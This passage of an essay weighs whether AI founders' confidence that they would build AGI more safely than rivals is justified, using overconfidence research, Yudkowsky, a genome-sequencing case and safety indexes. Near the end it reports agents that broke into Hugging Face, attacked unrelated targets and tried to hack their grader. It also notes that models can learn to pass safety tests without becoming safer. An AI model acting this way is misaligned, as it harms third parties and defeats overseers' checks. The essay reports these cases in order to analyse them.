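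Grieco and Hogarth instead think that excess entry happens because people like uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, and that overconfidence as such plays no role. But their experiment also found reference group neglect, in which people fail to consider that their competitors chose to enter too. This finding matters most for AI founders, because almost all their competitors also chose to compete.

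Overplacement, or believing oneself better than others by more than the facts support, is also less universal than commonly thought. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short quizzes, each scored out of ten, and had them estimate their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes, students placed themselves about half a point too high relative to the other person. On hard quizzes, they placed themselves 1.4 points too low, even though they overestimated their own scores, guessing 1.5 on average when they got 0.7.

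Moore and Healy think this happens because people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. For example, a student expects to score 5 on a quiz and gets 9. She concludes that the quiz was easier than she expected and that she did well, so she might guess that the others got 7. If they also got 9, she has placed herself two points too high relative to them. After a surprisingly hard quiz, the same reasoning makes her place herself too low.

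Building AGI looks very hard, so on this theory most researchers should think they are worse at it than others, even if they overestimate their own chances of success. Collins adds that too few people enter markets that look difficult, so markets don't always attract too many entrants. Developers are more likely to think they are better than their rivals at safety, because they see their own precautions every day and mostly hear about their rivals' when something goes wrong. Moore and Healy point out that people are especially likely to think they surpass others in virtues that are common but hard to observe, such as honesty. Carefulness and good intentions are also hard to observe.

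Even if researchers judged themselves correctly on average, founders would overrate themselves because of a selection effect. The people who start companies are mostly those with the highest opinion of their own abilities. Suppose 1,000 researchers differ in how safely they would run an AI company, with a standard deviation of 1, and each judges their own ability with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If everyone who thinks they are at least 2 above average starts a company, there will be about 79 founders. On average, they will rate themselves 2.6 above the average researcher but actually be 1.3 above.

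These founders are right that they are safer than most researchers, since the typical founder is in about the top tenth, but they think the difference is twice as large as it is. They also compete with other founders, who are on average equally safe. The argument for building AGI oneself requires a founder to be safer than whoever would otherwise win, and being safer than most researchers doesn't establish that.

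### When to trust oneself against the consensus

Never trusting one's own judgement would be a bad rule, because experts do sometimes miss things. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to work out when this happens. He is now one of the fiercest opponents of building superintelligence, but his book contains the best-known defence of the sort of confidence founders need.

Scott Alexander's *Book review* illustrates the problem with the example of a $20 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station. If the bill has been there for a week, something must be odd about it, because otherwise one of the thousands of people passing by would have picked it up. Similarly, an amateur who thinks a stock is underpriced is probably mistaken, because professionals would already have bought it. But taken too far, this reasoning would imply that nothing anywhere can be badly run.

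Yudkowsky answers that people leave a problem unsolved if those who could solve it gain nothing by doing so, if they can't tell which expert to believe, or if many people would have to change at once. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which for years kept the money supply too low. Alexander illustrates the bankers' incentives with invented numbers. A banker gets +10 if the economy booms, whether the policy was tight or loose money. If the economy collapses, the banker gets 0 under tight money, the respectable policy, and −10 under loose money. A banker who thinks tight money has a 50% chance of working can expect 5 from it, and so will switch only if loose money seems to have more than a 75% chance. Yudkowsky could therefore believe the bank was wrong without believing he was cleverer than its economists. He also hadn't worked out the better policy himself, but had sided with economists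 who already argued for it.

On this account, a founder who says the existing developers are careless should also be able to say what stops them from being careful, and why the same thing won't stop the new company.

*Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, describes how people asked Yudkowsky why he and his colleagues at MIRI, a small institute for AI safety research, thought they could do better than universities. He said that individual donors funded MIRI, so its researchers could take on long, risky projects without having to publish constantly. The tradeoff was that they could no longer compete for places in the best journals.

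AI founders usually blame their rivals' carelessness on bad leaders or commercial pressure. A new company can have better leaders, but it will face the same commercial pressure once it needs billions of dollars for chips. To escape it, as MIRI escaped academic publishing, the company would have to stop competing for customers and investors, and it would then probably fall behind the frontier. Safe Superintelligence has given up customers for now but still needs investors. Anthropic has both customers and investors, so its claim to be safer has to rest mostly on its people and the rules they set themselves.

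Yudkowsky also warns against thinking one can win a competition just by being better at the thing one cares about. He estimates that 99 times out of 100, someone who knows a better way to do something can't make money from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thinks defying consensus usually fails in an open competition for a scarce prize, but can make sense where institutions have bad incentives. If he is right, founders should be more suspicious of their belief that they can build AGI first than of their belief that the leading companies are cutting corners.

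Even Yudkowsky thinks that justified cases are rare. He writes that a person might, with years of work, substantially improve on what their civilisation knows between zero and two times in a lifetime. A few people can do so up to ten times, and anyone who claims more is a crackpot. A founder who claims to be better than everyone else at building AGI, making it safe and deciding what humanity should do with it is already claiming three such improvements, more than Yudkowsky expects from most people in a lifetime.

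### When equally informed people disagree

The forum post *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for a much humbler attitude, in which something seeming true to you should count for no more than its seeming true to someone else who is equally likely to be right. One well-known argument for this view uses a 1976 proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He showed that two perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions can't keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them, so if two people do keep disagreeing under those conditions, at least one of them must be making a mistake.

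Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Amodei have all at least implied that AGI would be safer in their hands than in the others'. At most one of them can be right, so each claim has, on average, at most a 25% chance of being true before we look at any details.

Yudkowsky replies that people should use everything they know about how well they reason, including whether they have learned to avoid common mistakes. Someone who gave every opinion equal weight would have to believe in God, because most people do. Another forum post, *Against Modesty’s Bailey*, accepts that other people's opinions are evidence but rejects the stronger claim that you should defer to experts unless you can cite specific information they lack.

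That seems right, but anyone can say they reason unusually well. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, its defender replies that people are entitled to bet against experts only if they can reliably tell when they know better. That requires a track record, and he calls the record of Yudkowsky's community "highly adverse", partly because specialists are usually unimpressed by its answers to questions in their fields. A more sympathetic *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, also concludes that people who claim to see what institutions have missed should have decent evidence of being above average.

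The founders have some information that outsiders lack, because they have worked together. Amodei says he saw Altman deny the existence of a contract clause that Amodei then read aloud. If so, this gave him good reason to trust Altman less, but not to trust himself more. Founders tend to know their rivals' faults from experience and their own mostly from introspection, which is a poor way to find out whether one would abuse power.

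### Where experience makes intuition reliable

Experienced AI researchers often have a strong sense of what will work and what is safe. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts go wrong, while Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

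Nurses in intensive care can notice that a newborn has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because sick babies show similar signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Political experts have much less to learn from. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of case this is. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced he could tell how each would turn out. He stayed convinced even after the results showed that his assessments were practically worthless. Kahneman and Klein think people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. In Moore and Healy's experiment, the ranges that students were 90% confident in contained the actual score only 73%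 of the time.

The same person can also be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. An AI developer's work varies at least as much:

| What the developer has to judge | How regular it is | When it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| How well a larger model will predict text | Very | In weeks or months |
| Whether filters stop known kinds of misuse | Fairly, though attackers adapt | Often in days, but some successes go unseen |
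| Whether a model behaves well when nobody is testing it | Uncertain | Late, and incompletely |
| When AGI will arrive | Not very | In years |
| Whether people can control a superintelligence | Unknown | Only after building one |
| How its leaders would use AGI | Unknown | Only after they have it |

The people who run frontier developers have had excellent practice at the judgement in the first row, and they have often been right when others doubted them. They may naturally feel just as sure about the judgements in the last two rows, though they have had no practice at making them.

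People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Safety testing could mislead AI researchers similarly. If they keep training a model until it passes their tests, the results will improve whether the model is getting safer or just better at passing tests, and the researchers will grow more confident either way.

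### How to tell whether confidence is justified

If introspection is unreliable, founders and the people who judge them need other evidence. One kind is a good forecasting record, with the predictions written down beforehand and the wrong ones included. Yudkowsky recommends betting real money. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, lost, and has had more faith in physicists since. A developer could publish predictions of how its next model will do in outsiders' safety tests and let the outsiders score them. The forecasts have to concern the belief in question, because a developer that can predict how capable a model will be may not be able to predict how it will misbehave.

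A founder can also ask whether a rival could cite the same evidence. Suppose 20% of developers are unusually careful. All of them say safety comes first, but so do 90% of the others. Hearing a developer say it then raises the chance that it is careful only from 20% to about 22%. Now suppose 60% of the careful developers would turn down a lucrative but risky contract, and only 15% of the others would. Seeing a developer turn one down raises the chance from 20% to 50%.

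Outsiders should check a company's claim to be the safest too, because its staff have shares in it and many of them joined because they already believed the claim. The outsiders need to see what the staff see and be free to publish bad news, because a good report means much less if the company can choose which results come out.

Finally, founders can commit to stopping if they turn out to be wrong. A company that is confident of passing a safety test loses little by promising to halt if it fails. The promise works only if the company defines failure clearly, someone else judges whether it has failed, and breaking the promise would hurt the company more than keeping it. A company that refuses to promise doesn't necessarily doubt itself, since it may just fear that rivals won't stop, but it then can't use its confidence to reassure others.

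### The race for the human genome

These tests are easier to apply to a race that has finished. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a deadline of 2005. Its laboratories broke the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and sequenced them one at a time. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would skip the mapping, break the entire genome into tiny fragments, sequence those, and use computers to work out how they fitted together. Venter said this would take three years and cost $200–300 million.

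Many geneticists thought the method would fail because the human genome has so many repeated sequences that computers wouldn't be able to place the fragments. But Venter had evidence that it could work. In 1995 he and his colleagues had used it to sequence a bacterium, the first free-living organism to be sequenced. The human genome is well over a thousand times longer than the bacterium's, so Celera tested the method on the fruit fly next and published the result in March 2000. Venter could also explain why his rivals weren't doing the same thing. The public laboratories had spent years on their maps and had divided the chromosomes among themselves, so switching would have been awkward.

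Both teams announced drafts at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Venter was right about the speed. His belief that Celera could do better than the public project is harder to judge, because Celera used the public data as well as its own. Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued in 2002 that Celera had therefore never shown that its method alone could sequence a human genome. Celera's scientists disagreed, and later researchers used versions of the method for many other species. The public project finished a much more complete sequence in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

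Venter was right about the science, but his company's control of the results held back other scientists. Celera wanted to sell access to its data, so it restricted what other people could do with them. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public sequence from the start. She estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

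Mistakes in this race did fairly little harm, because anyone with access could compare the two drafts and scientists could correct an error in the next version. Venter's confidence in his method was reasonable partly because he could try it on the genomes of a bacterium and a fly before the human genome. A developer can test its safety methods on weaker models too, but it doesn't know whether a superintelligence would behave like a larger version of those models.

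### Which developers can build it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the best evidence that they can build frontier AI, because they keep building it. OpenAI's founders also proved Musk wrong after he told them in 2018 that they were certain to fail against Google.

The neolabs have much less to show. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six of them will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if the company doesn't release it, if independent experts consider it equally good.

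| Company | Raised so far | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | First round still open | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
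| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Two of these companies have released models that outsiders can rank. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, placed thirteenth of roughly a hundred when it joined Artificial Analysis's index. The first model from Reflection AI, which lets anyone download its models, scored 30 in October 2026, when fifth place required 54. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing. It has about 50 staff, and FutureSearch could verify only two of them as former senior staff of the three leading companies. Its early median comes mostly from its money and an agreement with Nvidia for priority access to new chips.

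The ranges are so wide that the exact dates mean little. FutureSearch also helped produce the AGI timelines behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, so it is inclined to think new entrants will arrive too late. The index doesn't suit companies like AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which hope to succeed with something other than language models. And a forecaster who looked mainly at money and chips would probably have dismissed Anthropic in 2021.

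FutureSearch concludes that investors in neolabs must be betting that superintelligence won't arrive soon, because if it does, OpenAI or Anthropic will almost certainly build it. This is a problem for neolab founders who think superintelligence is both near and dangerous. If it is near, they probably won't be the ones to build it, however safely they would have done so, and they have less reason to hurry if it is decades away.

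### Which developers are safer

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek a D. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people.

The institute wants to halt superintelligence development, so it may grade harshly, and companies that publish more about their precautions probably get better grades. But it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Meta. On this evidence, the leading three could fairly claim at the time to take more precautions than the companies below them, but not to be clearly safer than one another or ready for AGI. That isn't enough to support the founders' argument, because each of the three competes most closely with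 the other two.

We can learn less from disclosed incidents than one might expect. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is to his credit, since a rival could easily have used the episode to advertise its own superiority.

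He is probably also right about the statistics. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is twice as prone to serious accidents as Anthropic, and a 50% chance that the two are equally prone. The chance that the first such accident happens at OpenAI is two-thirds in the first case and one-half in the second. Learning that it did happen there raises the probability that OpenAI is the more dangerous company only from 50% to 57%. Counting incidents would be even less informative, because a company that looks for and reports them will seem worse than one that doesn't.

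Anthropic's record of forecasts is mixed, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. Amodei was right, earlier than most people, that larger models would keep getting better. But Anthropic was too optimistic when it based its 2023 safety policy on being able to tell when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival is careless, so neither company has a commitment that would reliably stop it if its confidence proved misplaced. Embedded evaluators would properly test that confidence once they have all the access that both companies promised.

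### Who would use the power well

No one has had control of AGI, so the closest evidence is how founders have behaved when others tried to limit their power over a company. By Altman's account, Musk refused in 2017 to put in writing that his control of OpenAI would be temporary. In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer that people shouldn't trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he was back in charge within five days.

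Altman may have deserved to return, and hundreds of employees wanted him to. But the board could remove him only with the agreement of staff and investors, who had a lot of money at stake in the company's success and would have even more if OpenAI had just built AGI. Amodei, Hassabis and Sutskever haven't faced such a test at the companies they founded, so their supporters are judging them mostly on impressions of their character, as Kahneman judged his officer candidates.
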